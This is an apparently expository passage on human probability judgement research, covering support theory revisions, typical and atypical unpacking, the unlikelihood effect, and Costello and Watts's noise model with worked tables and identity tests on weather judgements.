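Wallsten and colleagues' 300 pairs of statements also concerned the order of two things, but the two probabilities in a pair summed to almost exactly 1 on average. The difference may lie in how much people knew. Someone who vaguely remembers that the Monroe Doctrine was early has a reason to raise one probability and lower the other, whereas someone who knows nothing about freezing points can easily count the lack of evidence against one statement and forget to count it against the other.

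### Treating the two hypotheses differently

In 2001, Krantz and Osherson extended support theory with Idson and other colleagues. Their experiments produced two-way totals both above and below 1. The original equation cannot give either result, because it treats the focal hypothesis and the alternative alike. They revised it so that evidence for the two could affect the judgement differently. When they used people's ratings of the evidence for and against a statement to predict the probabilities that people gave, the revised equation was more accurate than the original. Some improvement was expected, because an equation that allows the two sides to differ has more freedom to fit the data.

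A simple formula shows how unequal attention can push the total either way. Suppose the judge gives the alternative's actual support a weight a, between 0 and 1, and fills in the rest with m, the support that an ordinary alternative would have:

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + a × s(B) + (1 − a) × m].

With a = 0.8 and m = 1, two equally supported hypotheses give these totals:

| Support for each hypothesis | Each judgement | Total for the two |
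|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.05 |

When evidence is scarce, the judge overestimates the support for the alternative, and the total falls below 1. When both hypotheses have strong evidence, the judge underestimates that support, and the total exceeds 1. If the question makes people consider both hypotheses fully, as in the follow-up study, *a* and the total both equal 1.

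Two researchers who had helped to develop support theory, Lyle Brenner and Yuval Rottenstreich, also changed its equation. Their *asymmetric support theory* gives each hypothesis one support value when it is focal and another when it is the alternative:

P(A, B) = s_f(A) / [s_f(A) + s(B)].

If focal support is 20% lower than ordinary support, two equally supported hypotheses are each judged to have a probability of 0.8/1.8, for a total of 0.89. If it is 20% higher, the total is 1.09. Narens reports that Brenner and Rottenstreich consistently found totals below 1 when people judged by the size of a category, and above 1 when they judged by similarity, for example by how well a person matches a stereotype.

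They also suggested that earlier studies had found totals so close to 1 because those studies used precise hypotheses, such as "Microsoft will close above seventy dollars", which people picture in the same way whether they are focal or not. The options traders' judgements fit this explanation. Their probabilities for Microsoft's price typically totalled about 1.50 over four ranges, but 0.98 over two. The freezing points of gasoline and alcohol are harder to explain this way. "Higher than" is also precise, so the asymmetry there would have to come from attention rather than vagueness.

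Doubling the number of support values makes the theory more flexible, but it still rules out some patterns. The odds of A against B are now s_f(A)/s(B), so for four exclusive hypotheses

odds(A, B) × odds(C, D) = odds(A, D) × odds(C, B).

If A and C have focal supports of 4 and 2, and B and D have supports of 2 and 1 as alternatives, the left side is 2 × 2 and the right side is 4 × 1, so both equal 4. The equality fails if A's support depends on its opponent, as the cyclists' support seemed to in the simulated races. Asymmetric support theory can therefore explain totals other than 1, but not support that changes with the opponent.

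### Lists of typical and atypical members

Rottenstreich also worked on experiments that challenged the theory's claim about lists. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) compared packed descriptions, such as doing business with "a European country", with descriptions that listed a few members and a catch-all, such as "England, France, or some other European country". People's estimates stayed the same when the listed members were typical but fell when they were atypical. For example, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease".

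Under support theory, listing a category's members can only raise the category's estimated probability or leave it unchanged, because each member adds some support or none. The catch-all at the end of the list should preserve whatever support the category had before.

Sloman and colleagues proposed instead that people interpret both descriptions narrowly. People asked about "a disease" think of typical diseases, while people asked about a list think mainly of the diseases it names, even if the question adds "or any other disease". The named diseases replace the typical ones, so the estimate can fall. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai explain in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* that the result depends on how typical the listed members are and how much support they have. The alternative always has a support of 8 in the following invented figures.

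| Members listed in the question | Support of the members considered | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.50 |
| Typical | 8 | 0.50 |
| Atypical, with weak support | 4 | 0.33 |
| Atypical, with strong support | 12 | 0.60 |

The last row shows that atypical members do not always lower an estimate. They lower it only if they have less support than the members they replace. Sloman and colleagues also found evidence for this prediction.

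An earlier experiment tested whether thinking of an atypical member is enough. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 British and American students about eight situations. In one, an energetic eight-year-old called Sarah loves her stuffed animals, and the question is how likely she is to hate some types of pets. Some students answered this packed question, while others were asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". Two more groups answered the packed question after studying a list of words that included "tarantulas" or "horses" for a memory test.

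| Where the example appeared | Example that fitted the event well | Example that fitted it badly |
|---|---|---|
| In the question | 57.3% | 44.6% |
| Only in the list of words | 55.1% | 55.0% |

The average answer to the packed question was 56.2%. Only the poorly fitting example in the question made a clear difference, lowering the estimate by almost 12 percentage points. The example had to be part of what people were judging to have this effect, and having "horses" fresh in memory was not enough.

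This comparison calls for caution, first because it rests on seven situations, after the researchers dropped one in which the students' ratings of the two examples contradicted their own classification. When the researchers treated the situations as a sample, the drop of 12 points was statistically significant, but the overall interaction in the table was not. Second, the examples differed in support as well as in how well they fitted, since a child is more likely to hate tarantulas than horses.

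### Do people think the question is about something else?

Listing unusual members of a category may make people think that the question concerns a smaller or different category. Someone asked about travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" might think the question means a city in Eastern Europe. A lower estimate would then be correct for the question as that person understood it.

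The researchers tried to prevent this by stating the alternative, for example "as opposed to not travelling to any European city". Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai also tested it directly. They told 102 Italians that Paolo had predicted that Maria would go on holiday to one of three listed countries "or some other European country", and asked whether various facts, such as a trip to Denmark, supported Paolo's prediction. The listed countries were either similar (Austria, Germany and Switzerland) or diverse (Austria, Ireland and Portugal). Participants judged twelve such predictions, each about a different category. On average, they classified all the facts correctly for 9.6 predictions with similar examples and 10.6 with diverse ones. When each category was analysed separately, the difference was reliable for presents, university majors and family activities, but not for holiday countries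 or the other categories.

People therefore do misread some categories, but this does not seem to explain why different lists produce different estimates. The same researchers had found higher probabilities for lists of diverse examples than for lists of similar ones, and the difference was comparable whether or not people tended to misread the category. They had used pilot studies to match the examples in the two kinds of list for typicality and support.

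In a first experiment, 86 people gave lists of similar examples an average probability of 49% and lists of diverse examples 55%, with the packed descriptions in between. Listing examples might therefore raise or lower a category's judged probability, depending on which examples are listed together. The researchers suspected that diverse examples bring more of the category to mind. But in a later experiment with 494 people, neither the number nor the variety of further examples that people produced accounted for the effect, so its cause remains uncertain.

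### Can support theory accommodate the lower estimates?

Rottenstreich and Tversky's version of the theory has a partial defence, because it requires a list to have at least as much support as the packed description only when the judge recognises that both cover the same possibilities. A participant who takes "some other European city" to mean an Eastern European one does not meet this condition. The defence is weaker for participants who classify Denmark correctly and still give a lower estimate.

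Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest several repairs. Support could be negative, so that an unlikely member counts against the category. Listed members could replace others, as in the narrow-interpretation account. Or people could average the members' support when they judge by similarity and add it when they judge by frequency. Two members with supports of 6 and 2 would then give 4 if averaged and 8 if added.

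Averaging would explain a result that Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sanjay Sood reported in 1999. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious single woman. They gave more support to "Linda is a journalist" than to "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the second statement is true whenever the first is. The pattern did not appear when they were asked about a randomly chosen American, a question that encourages people to think about frequencies.

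The distinction between similarity and frequency does not fit all the results, however. Homicide and natural causes are both causes of death, yet listing "by an acquaintance or by a stranger" raised estimates for homicide, while listing "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" lowered them for natural causes. A more promising difference is that the homicide list covers the whole category without a catch-all that people might neglect, so they cannot overlook an important kind of homicide.

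Atypical components also affect judgements other than probability. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, found that dividing a complex task into components could lengthen, shorten or not change people's estimates of how long it would take, depending on how typical the components were. A theory only about how people use probability scales would not explain this.

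### Details that make an event seem complicated

In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) report six studies in which extra detail often made an event seem less likely. The effect was strongest when people already had the details in mind. They attribute the effect to *processing fluency*, the ease with which people take in information. A longer description is harder to take in, and people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

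To take an invented example, card players know that hearts and diamonds are the red suits, so replacing "a red card" with "a heart or a diamond" makes the description more complicated without reminding them of a forgotten possibility. But a mechanic who reads a list of obscure faults may remember causes they would otherwise have missed, and this could outweigh the added complexity.

Because people already think of typical members, narrow interpretation predicts that listing them will leave the estimate unchanged, whereas the fluency account predicts that it will lower the estimate. Sloman and colleagues found no change. Both accounts could still be right if listing the members also made them more salient and this cancelled the effect of the added difficulty.

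### Several small probabilities instead of one large one

In 2023, Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor described an "unlikelihood effect" that arises when people are told the probabilities instead of estimating them. In one scenario, everyone has a 58% chance of getting an infection from a flea bite. Some participants read that the whole 58% came from one kind of flea, while others read that it came from seven kinds, with probabilities mostly between 7% and 10%. The second group rated the infection as less likely on a slider without numbers. Karmarkar and Kupor found the effect in 13 experiments and proposed that the small probabilities made people think of reasons why the infection was unlikely.

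Moritz Ingendahl, Johanna Woitzel and Hans Alves reanalysed those experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*. In many of them, most people who saw several probabilities gave ratings near the correct total, while a minority gave very low ones. Some of this minority seemed to average the probabilities, which in the flea example gives about 8%. Others apparently took 8% to mean 8% of the 58%. In five of the original experiments, the people who saw several probabilities never saw the total.

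The team then ran six preregistered experiments, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data. In three of these, with 1,198 people altogether, they repeated the flea scenario with different kinds of help:

| Help given before or during the judgement | Size of the effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| A pie chart of the probabilities | 0.23 |
| A similar addition problem | 0.00 |

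These results strongly suggest that failure to add the numbers caused most of the effect in this scenario. Help with addition was less effective in other scenarios. When a 96% risk from a vitamin deficiency was split into 21 small risks, a pie chart reduced the effect only from 1.39 to 0.87 standard deviations. With two causes of 46% and 40%, practice at addition reduced it from 0.85 to 0.37. Few people can add 21 numbers in their heads, but 46 and 40 are easy to add, so something besides arithmetic probably plays a part.

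One possible explanation is the anchoring that Rottenstreich and Tversky described. A person who starts at 46% and adjusts too little for the second cause will finish below 86%. The small numbers probably don't usually work by prompting thoughts of safety, since 77% of participants in the original experiment on this question listed no such thoughts.

### Which conditions predict the direction

The typicality account is the clearest about when a list should change an estimate. If a list names a few members and leaves the rest to a catch-all, typical members should not change the estimate, and atypical ones should move it towards their own level of support. A list that covers the whole category, as with homicide, should be more likely to raise the estimate, especially when it reminds people of something. Sloman and colleagues derived their predictions about typicality and support before testing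 them. The prediction for the 2001 experiment, that only the poorly fitting example in the question would matter, was also made in advance.

To apply these conditions to a new question, an experimenter has to find out which members people would think of without a list, and then measure the support for those members and for the listed ones. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai matched the examples in their two kinds of list, but did not predict how either would compare with the packed description. In the 2001 experiment, the students rated the examples only after judging the probabilities, and those judgements could have influenced the ratings. The fluency account needs similar measurements, because the same list can make forgotten possibilities easier to recall and the description harder to read. Unless both effects are measured, the account could fit either a rise or a fall in judged probability.

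For two outcomes, the attention account predicts totals below 1 when both have weak evidence and above 1 when both have strong evidence, provided that people neglect the alternative. The change in wording in the freezing-point questions tested this prediction. Windschitl also manipulated the strength of evidence in his scenarios. When participants answered in percentages, their totals for two outcomes rose above 100% with strong evidence, as predicted, but did not fall clearly below 100% with weak evidence. However, his participants judged both outcomes, so they were less likely to neglect the alternative.

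Weak evidence does not have the same effect when there are more outcomes. When the only evidence was a physics course, people's judged probabilities for the four majors still totalled 1.42. The lack of evidence may have lowered their judgements, but not by enough to offset the support that the other three majors lost when people grouped them together.

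## Random error and memory as explanations

Judgements can be subadditive even if people treat every description of an event alike and only make random mistakes. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts showed this in *Surprisingly Rational* with a model of counting from memory. The mistakes don't cancel out over many judgements because, when an event is rare, a judge has many more chances to count an instance that never happened than to miss one that did.

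### Counting with occasional mistakes

In the model, a person's memory holds m episodes, such as days. Each episode has a mark for every kind of event, set to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. To judge how likely rain is, the person reads the rain mark on every episode, counts the 1s and divides by m. Each reading is wrong with probability d, the noise rate, whether the mark is 1 or 0.

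Suppose that it rained on 30 of 100 remembered days and that d is 0.1. On average, the judge reads 27 of the 30 rainy days correctly and mistakes 7 of the 70 dry days for rainy ones. The count is 34, so the estimate is 0.34. In general, if P is the true share of episodes that contain the event,

average estimate = P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d.

The two kinds of mistake balance when P is 0.5. The average estimate is too high for less likely events and too low for more likely ones. This is the same pull towards 50% that could raise totals in the college-major experiments, with λ = 2d. If d reached 0.5, each reading would be as likely to be wrong as right, and the average estimate would be 50% for every event.

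For n exclusive events, the average estimates add up to (1 − 2d)P + nd, where P is now the probability of their disjunction. The disjunction has its own mark, which the judge reads once per episode, so its average estimate is (1 − 2d)P + d. The excess is therefore

[(1 − 2d)P + nd] − [(1 − 2d)P + d] = (n − 1)d.

With d = 0.1, three exclusive events give these figures:

| Event | True share of episodes | Average estimate |
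|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Sum of the three | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| "A, B or C", judged as one event | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| None of the three | 0.4 | 0.42 |

The excess is 0.20, twice the noise rate. The person reads three marks on every episode to judge the parts, but only one to judge the whole. Since the events are exclusive, the two extra marks are always 0s, and each has a 10% chance of adding a false instance to the count.

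The members of a partition have a combined probability of 1, so their average estimates add up to

T = (1 − 2d) + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d.

In the example, A, B, C and "none of the three" form a partition of four events, and T is 0.78 + 0.42 = 1.20. The surplus is (n − 2)d because the experimenter compares the sum with exactly 1. It would be (n − 1)d if the sum were compared with a noisy judge's average estimate for a certain event, which is only 1 − d.

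With two outcomes, T is 1 at any noise rate. For example, judgements of 0.58 and 0.42 sum to 1. Costello and Watts count this as an advantage over support theory, which they say needs a separate rule to explain binary complementarity. The comparison is unfair, because support theory's formula gives the same result without an extra rule.

*Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* found that estimates for an incomplete list of parts sometimes add up to more than the estimate for the whole, and the model can explain this too. Suppose someone ate 35% of their dinners in restaurants, 20% in Italian ones and 10% in Chinese ones. With d = 0.1, the average estimate is 0.38 for restaurants, 0.26 for Italian ones and 0.18 for Chinese ones. The estimates for Italian and Chinese restaurants sum to 0.44, more than the estimate for all restaurants.

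### Mistaking one memory for another

Hilbert (2012), in *Toward a Synthesis of Cognitive Biases*, describes memory as a noisy channel, information theory's term for a process that sometimes turns an input into the wrong output. If there are two possibilities, such as "cancer" and "any other cause", and each comes through correctly with probability α, the estimate for the first is αP + (1 − α)(1 − P). This is Costello and Watts's equation with α = 1 − d.

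Hilbert attributes subadditivity to noise in people's estimates, which they make by comparing each part of an event with everything else. The noise pulls estimates toward 50%. Most parts of a finely divided event have a probability below 50%, so their estimates rise. With only two outcomes, noise raises one estimate by as much as it lowers the other, so their sum doesn't change.

Hilbert's framework covers more than Costello and Watts's noise model. Hilbert argues that similar noise could produce eight known biases, and leaves open whether the errors arise when people store information or when they retrieve it. Because it is more general, the framework predicts only that totals will rise with the number of parts and the amount of noise, while Costello and Watts's model also predicts by how much.

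Hilbert reviews two older experiments relevant to the assumption that errors are equally common in both directions. In one, DuCharme (1970) told people someone's height and asked how likely the person was to be a man or a woman. In the data behind the task, 92% of people taller than 167.1 cm were men, but participants gave less extreme estimates. They showed no bias for heights between 163.3 and 167.1 cm, where 51% were men. Equal error rates predict this lack of bias, because a 50% estimate should shift if one kind of mistake is more common.

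In the other experiment, Hockley (1984) collected 47,120 judgements of whether a word was appearing for the first, second or third time. People correctly identified 97.1% of first appearances but only 74.2% of third appearances, and they mistook most of the other third appearances for second ones. The results support the idea that people confuse similar memories. Error rates also differed widely within this one task, from about 3% to 26%, so using a single d for every event is a considerable simplification.

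Similarity has a larger role in *MINERVA-DM* (Dougherty, Gettys and Ogden, 1999), which extended D. L. Hintzman's model of memory to judgements of likelihood. The model stores each experience as a set of features, with some errors. A question acts as a probe, and the estimate depends on how many stored experiences resemble the probe closely enough. Someone asked about deaths from heart attack might therefore count some deaths from stroke, and vice versa. Adding the two estimates counts these deaths twice, whereas a single estimate for a broader category, such as circulatory disease, counts them once.

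Costello and Watts object that such false matches can only add to a count, so the model can only raise estimates. If an event has a probability of 0.8 and its complement 0.2, and false matches add 0.05 to each, the two estimates sum to 1.10. For the sum to be 1, one estimate would have to fall by as much as the other rises.

Hilbert, however, treats Minerva-DM as a symmetric channel when people judge two outcomes, such as whether a person of a given height is a man or a woman. The two descriptions are compatible if they apply to different steps. For example, false matches may inflate the two counts to 0.85 and 0.25, and the judge then compares them by dividing each by their total, 1.10. The final estimates, 0.77 and 0.23, sum to 1 and are both closer to 0.5 than the true values. Costello and Watts's objection therefore applies to estimates taken directly from the counts, but not to a model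 that adds this comparison.

### Alternatives that do not come to mind

To compare an outcome with its alternatives, a judge first has to think of them. Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, give the example of a doctor judging whether a patient has bronchitis. The doctor recalls other possible diagnoses, such as asthma and emphysema, and weighs bronchitis against them using support theory's formula. Any diagnosis that doesn't come to mind is missing from the denominator, which raises the estimate for bronchitis.

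Suppose four possible outcomes have supports of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If people compare each outcome with all three alternatives, T is 1. T rises to 1.13 if they think of only the two strongest alternatives, and to 1.53 if they think of only the strongest one. People who can keep more alternatives in mind should therefore be less subadditive.

Dougherty and Hunter (2003) tested this in *Probability judgment and subadditivity* using working memory capacity, roughly how much information a person can hold in mind and use at once. In their first experiment, participants learned the material in the laboratory before judging probabilities. Those with lower capacity gave more subadditive judgements, even after the researchers allowed for differences in short-term memory. Judgements were also more subadditive when all the plausible alternatives were weak. This fits the explanation, because people tend to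 recall strong alternatives more easily than weak ones.

The second experiment found the same link with working memory when people made judgements about populations. It also found that judgements became more subadditive under time pressure. The effect of time pressure is stronger evidence that memory search plays a causal role than the correlation with capacity is, because people with high capacity may differ from others in many ways, such as how carefully they work.

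Sprenger and colleagues gave people a second task to divide their attention. In two experiments, doing this task while judging made people's judgements more subadditive. In a third, people did the second task while learning the material and then judged with full attention. They gave higher probabilities than people who had learned without distraction, contrary to the prediction of HyGene, the memory model the researchers were testing. The number of alternatives people came up with statistically accounted for the whole difference.

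The noise model can explain the effects of distraction and time pressure if both raise the noise rate. It has more difficulty explaining the third experiment, because in the model people judge the probability of bronchitis by counting remembered cases of it, so the number of other diagnoses they think of should not matter. The evidence on this point is indirect, because the researchers measured how many alternatives people thought of but did not control the number.

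### Whether more variable judges are more biased

If misreadings cause the excess, they should also make a person's answers vary when the same question comes up again. In the noise model, a misreading changes the count by one, up or down, so each mark adds d(1 − d) to the variance of the count whether it is a 1 or a 0. For an estimate based on m episodes,

variance = d(1 − d)/m.

The number of episodes read, m, affects the variance of the estimates but not their average bias. With a noise rate of 0.25, someone who reads 100 episodes gives estimates with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, compared with 14 points for someone who reads only 10, but both have the same average excess. More variable judges should therefore be more biased only if they differ mainly in their noise rates and not in how many episodes they read. Similarly, people with greater working memory would be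 less subadditive only if they read episodes more accurately, not just because they read more of them.

Costello and Watts estimated a noise rate for each of 66 students from sums of their judgements about the weather in Ireland. They calculated each rate in six ways, and the results agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.79. Random variation can cause people to judge "A and B" to be more likely than A or B alone, or "A or B" to be less likely than one of its members. Students with higher noise rates made both mistakes more often, with a correlation of 0.57 for the first and 0.43 for the second.

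These correlations are weaker support for the model than they appear. The students answered each question only once, so the researchers inferred the noise rate from the size of each student's excess. Any stable habit that enlarged the excess, such as a preference for answers near 50%, would also have made the six estimates agree. More subadditive students did make more of the other two mistakes, but the study didn't test whether their answers would also have changed more if they had repeated the task.

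*Variance and accuracy in probability estimation from samples* (2020) identifies this as a general gap in noise theories, which usually assume that people's judgements vary enough to explain the biases. Asking people the same question repeatedly tests this assumption more directly. *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases* reports that people's answers vary substantially even when they have learned nothing new in between.

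Repeated judgements usually vary most near the middle of the scale and least near 0% and 100%, but the original noise model's variance formula above gives the same value for every event. The model can match this pattern if we assume that people consult a fresh random sample of m episodes each time instead of their entire memory. If q is the average estimate, the variance is then q(1 − q)/m, which is greatest when q is 50%. The averages stay the same, so the results for T and the excess do not change.

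This symmetric pattern does not always appear. *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements* (Tee, Sundh and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on the probabilities of dice rolls. People's answers were biased towards values below 50% and varied most in that range. The researchers conclude that the noise model's source of bias cannot produce this pattern of variation. The pattern could instead arise if people start by expecting probabilities to be low.

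### Noise rates implied by earlier totals

*Surprisingly Rational* does not apply its formula to the experiments on diagnoses, song contests or college majors, so the noise rates below are this report's own calculations. They use the formula for T, rearranged as d = (T − 1)/(n − 2). The totals for diagnoses are averages that Hilbert gives for the experiment in *Medicine in words and numbers*.

| Judgement | Outcomes (n) | T | Implied noise rate (d) |
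|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, short list | 3 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Diagnoses, long list | 6 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Oslo questions, printed scale | 4 | 1.55 | 0.28 |
| Oslo questions, printed scale | 5 | 1.93 | 0.31 |
| Song contest, students | 20 | 5.54 | 0.25 |
| Song contest, 2009 panel | 20 | 6.55 | 0.31 |
| Song contest, 2010 panel | 25 | 7.85 | 0.30 |
| Oslo questions, own numbers | 4 | 1.21 | 0.11 |
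| Oslo questions, own numbers | 5 | 1.23 | 0.08 |
| College majors, physics course | 4 | 1.42 | 0.21 |
| College majors, statistics course | 4 | 2.18 | 0.59 |

The formula accounts well for the effect of the number of outcomes. It gives the same noise rate for the two lists of diagnoses, although one total is 60 percentage points higher than the other. With a noise rate of about 0.3, it also predicts values close to most of the totals for the song contests and the printed scale, which range from 1.55 to 7.85. Support theory with a constant residual weight does worse. If all diagnoses had equal support, the weight would have to fall from 0.75 for the short list to 0.47 for the long one.

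These results support a constant pull towards 50%, but misreading memories is only one possible cause. Fox and Clemen's equal-shares account predicts the same totals when people compare each outcome with everything else. The Oslo students' noise rates were much lower when they wrote their own numbers than when they used a printed scale. The response format should not change how accurately people read their memories, so at least part of the pull must arise later, when they turn an impression into a number.

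The noise model fails more clearly on the college majors. A fixed noise rate, like any uniform pull towards 50%, cannot explain the enhancement effect. The rate of 0.59 for statistics would also mean that people misread their memories more often than they read them correctly. With the statistics course, three of the four majors received average probabilities above 50%. Symmetric noise below 0.5 never moves an average across 50%, so the underlying values for those three majors would also be above 50% and therefore incoherent, as with the physicians' prognoses.

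Costello and Watts limit their model to unconditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain on a random day. The probability of a major given a certain course is conditional, so the model does not cover it. The enhancement effect therefore does not count against the model, but the model also cannot explain why the totals for college majors exceed 1. Minerva-DM could help explain these totals, since it covers conditional judgements and counts similar cases. If a student of statistics resembles many remembered students of economics, psychology and sociology, all three counts could be high at once.

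### Different descriptions of one event

In the noise model, packed and unpacked descriptions get the same average estimate because both refer to the same episodes and the judge misreads them at the same rate. The model therefore predicts no implicit subadditivity, although it does predict explicit subadditivity. This agrees with Narens's view that the evidence for explicit subadditivity is much stronger than the evidence for implicit subadditivity. It conflicts with Rottenstreich and Tversky's finding that listing the kinds of homicide raises estimates, and with Sloman and colleagues' finding that listing atypical diseases lowers them.

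The random-error account might be repaired by assuming that longer descriptions cause more misreadings. Costello and Watts concede that equal noise for simple and combined events is unrealistic. More noise would pull estimates closer to 50%, raising them for homicide and lowering them for disease, as happened in the experiments. But among lists of natural causes of about equal length, those naming heart disease and cancer can raise estimates, while those naming asthma and the flu can lower them.

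The experiment about Sarah and her pets is even harder to explain by random error. A poorly fitting example lowered the average from 56.2% to 44.6%. If the noise rate is similar across the situations, extra noise could lower the average towards 50% but not below it.

A better fix is to let the description affect which episodes people recall. Costello and Watts's model treats category membership as all or nothing, though they accept that real memories probably belong to a category to varying degrees. *Memory and Probability Judgments* (2021) develops a model in which a hypothesis serves as a cue for recalling similar experiences, while other experiences interfere. A varied category such as "natural causes" is a poor cue for some of its members, so people underestimate its probability. Naming cancer would bring cancer deaths to mind and raise the estimate.

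Interference could explain the opposite result, because a list of rare diseases might block memories of common ones. *The Role of Part-Set Cuing and Retrieval Induced Forgetting* (2007) examined memory explanations of this kind for Sloman and colleagues' results. In part-set cuing, people who are shown some members of a set recall fewer of the others. A memory model that includes interference can explain changes in both directions, but it no longer predicts an excess of exactly (n − 1)d, because the number of missed or added episodes depends on the list.

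### Two outcomes that do not total 1

The noise model also implies that judgements of two outcomes should add up to 1 on average, whatever the evidence. Macchi and colleagues' total of about 0.90 for hard questions contradicts this, as do the totals above 1 that Idson and colleagues found.

The model can produce such totals if the two kinds of misreading have different rates. Let a be the chance of missing a real instance and b the chance of counting a false one. The average estimate becomes (1 − a)P + b(1 − P), and for a partition of n outcomes

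T = 1 − a + (n − 1)b.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, T is 0.90 for two outcomes and 1.10 for four. The same judge could therefore be superadditive with two outcomes and subadditive with four. The summed judgements of n separate parts would exceed the judgement of their disjunction by (n − 1)b, so the only error rate that would affect the excess is b, the rate for false instances.

This repair does not easily explain the freezing-point questions, whose total rose to about 1.01 when the wording mentioned both possibilities. The change in wording would have to make the two error rates almost equal. People also probably do not answer such questions by counting remembered cases, since hardly anyone remembers gasoline freezing.

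## Sums that should be zero for any pair of events

The additivity tests described so far need mutually exclusive events, which rules out most of the pairs that people think about, such as cloudy and rainy weather. *Surprisingly Rational* avoids this restriction by using people's judgements of more combinations of the same two events. Probability theory requires certain sums of these probabilities to be zero for any pair. An identity test computes the same sums from people's answers and checks whether they average zero. The noise model predicts that some of these averages will be zero and that others will differ from zero by a fixed amount.

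### Six judgements about two events

Suppose a person remembers 100 days, of which 60 were cloudy, 40 were rainy and 35 were both. Then 25 days were cloudy and not rainy, 5 were rainy and not cloudy, and 65 were cloudy or rainy. If the person misreads one mark in ten (d = 0.1), the noise model's formula, (1 − 2d)P + d, gives these average estimates:

| Event | True share of days | Average estimate |
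|---|---|---|
| A (cloudy) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| B (rainy) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| A and B | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| A or B | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| A and not B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| B and not A | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The best-known sum comes from the rule for overlapping events. Adding the 60 cloudy days to the 40 rainy days counts twice the 35 days that were both, so 60 + 40 − 35 = 65 days were cloudy or rainy. With every term on one side, the rule becomes X = 0 in the table below. The other seven sums follow from similar counting and also equal zero in probability theory.

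| Sum | Definition | Value for the estimates above | Noise model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| Y | P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 | 0 |
| Z1 | P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0.10 | d |
| Z2 | P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) | 0.10 | d |
| Z3 | P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | 0.10 | d |
| Z4 | P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(B) | 0.10 | d |
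| Z5 | P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0.20 | 2d |
| Z6 | P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + 2P(A and B) − P(A) − P(B) | 0.20 | 2d |

The last column follows from the effect of noise, which multiplies every true probability by 1 − 2d and then adds d. The true probabilities in each sum cancel, and they still cancel when all are multiplied by the same factor. This leaves one d for every judgement added, minus one d for every judgement subtracted. X and Y add two judgements and subtract two, which leaves zero. Z1 to Z4 add two and subtract one, which leaves d. Z5 adds three and subtracts one, and Z6 adds four (counting "A and B" twice) and subtracts two, so both leave 2d. These results don't depend on how likely the two events are or how often they occur together.

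Z1 is the sum most plainly related to subadditivity. It adds the judgements of two exclusive events, A and "B and not A", and subtracts the judgement of "A or B", which they make up together. For example, a cloudy or rainy day was either cloudy, or rainy without being cloudy. Z1 is therefore the excess, even though A and B themselves may overlap. Z2 instead divides "A or B" into B and "A and not B". Z3 divides the cloudy days into those with rain and those without, and Z4 divides the rainy days into those with cloud and those without. Z5 divides "A or B" into three exclusive parts, so its value in the noise model is the usual excess, (n − 1)d, which is 2d for n = 3. An experimenter can therefore test for subadditivity with any two events, provided that participants also judge the "and not" combinations.

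### Two experiments on Irish weather

In the first experiment in *Surprisingly Rational*, 83 people judged 12 pairs of weather events. X averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 100, very close to zero.

The second experiment added the "and not" questions, so that all eight sums could be calculated. Its 68 participants were computer science undergraduates at University College Dublin. The experiment paired each event in one set (cold, rainy, icy) with each event in another (windy, cloudy, sunny), which gave nine pairs. Both sets included common and rare kinds of weather. About half the students judged the probability that a randomly selected day in Ireland would be, for example, "cloudy and not cold". The others estimated how many of 100 random days would fit that description. The questions came in random order. The researchers excluded two participants who had given the same extreme answer to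 nearly every question, so each sum has 66 × 9 = 594 values.

| Sum | Mean (0–100 scale) | Standard deviation | Noise model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −3.90 | 27.7 | 0 |
| Y | 3.82 | 30.1 | 0 |
| Z1 to Z4 | 22.5 to 26.5 | 28 to 31.5 | d |
| Z5 | 48.74 | 42.2 | 2d |
| Z6 | 52.72 | 50.0 | 2d |

The main finding is that the same answers nearly cancelled in X but were subadditive by about 25 percentage points in Z1 to Z4. If those sums had also been near zero, the students would simply have been good at probability. A noise rate of 0.25 is also within the range of 0.20 to 0.31 that the formula for T implies for the lists of diagnoses, the song contests and the printed-scale questions in Oslo, although those experiments had little in common with this one.

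The students judged "A and B" more likely than A or B alone in 46% of cases (the conjunction fallacy), and judged "A or B" less likely than one of its members in 40%. How often a student made these mistakes was barely correlated with their average values of X and Y (−0.07 and −0.02). Costello and Watts take this as evidence against the view, associated with Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, that people judge probabilities with rules of thumb that ignore probability theory. They argue that such rules would produce zero only if they distorted four different judgements by amounts that happened to cancel. But in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (2016), they acknowledge that a rival model, in which people average the probabilities of the two events, also predicts that X will be zero.

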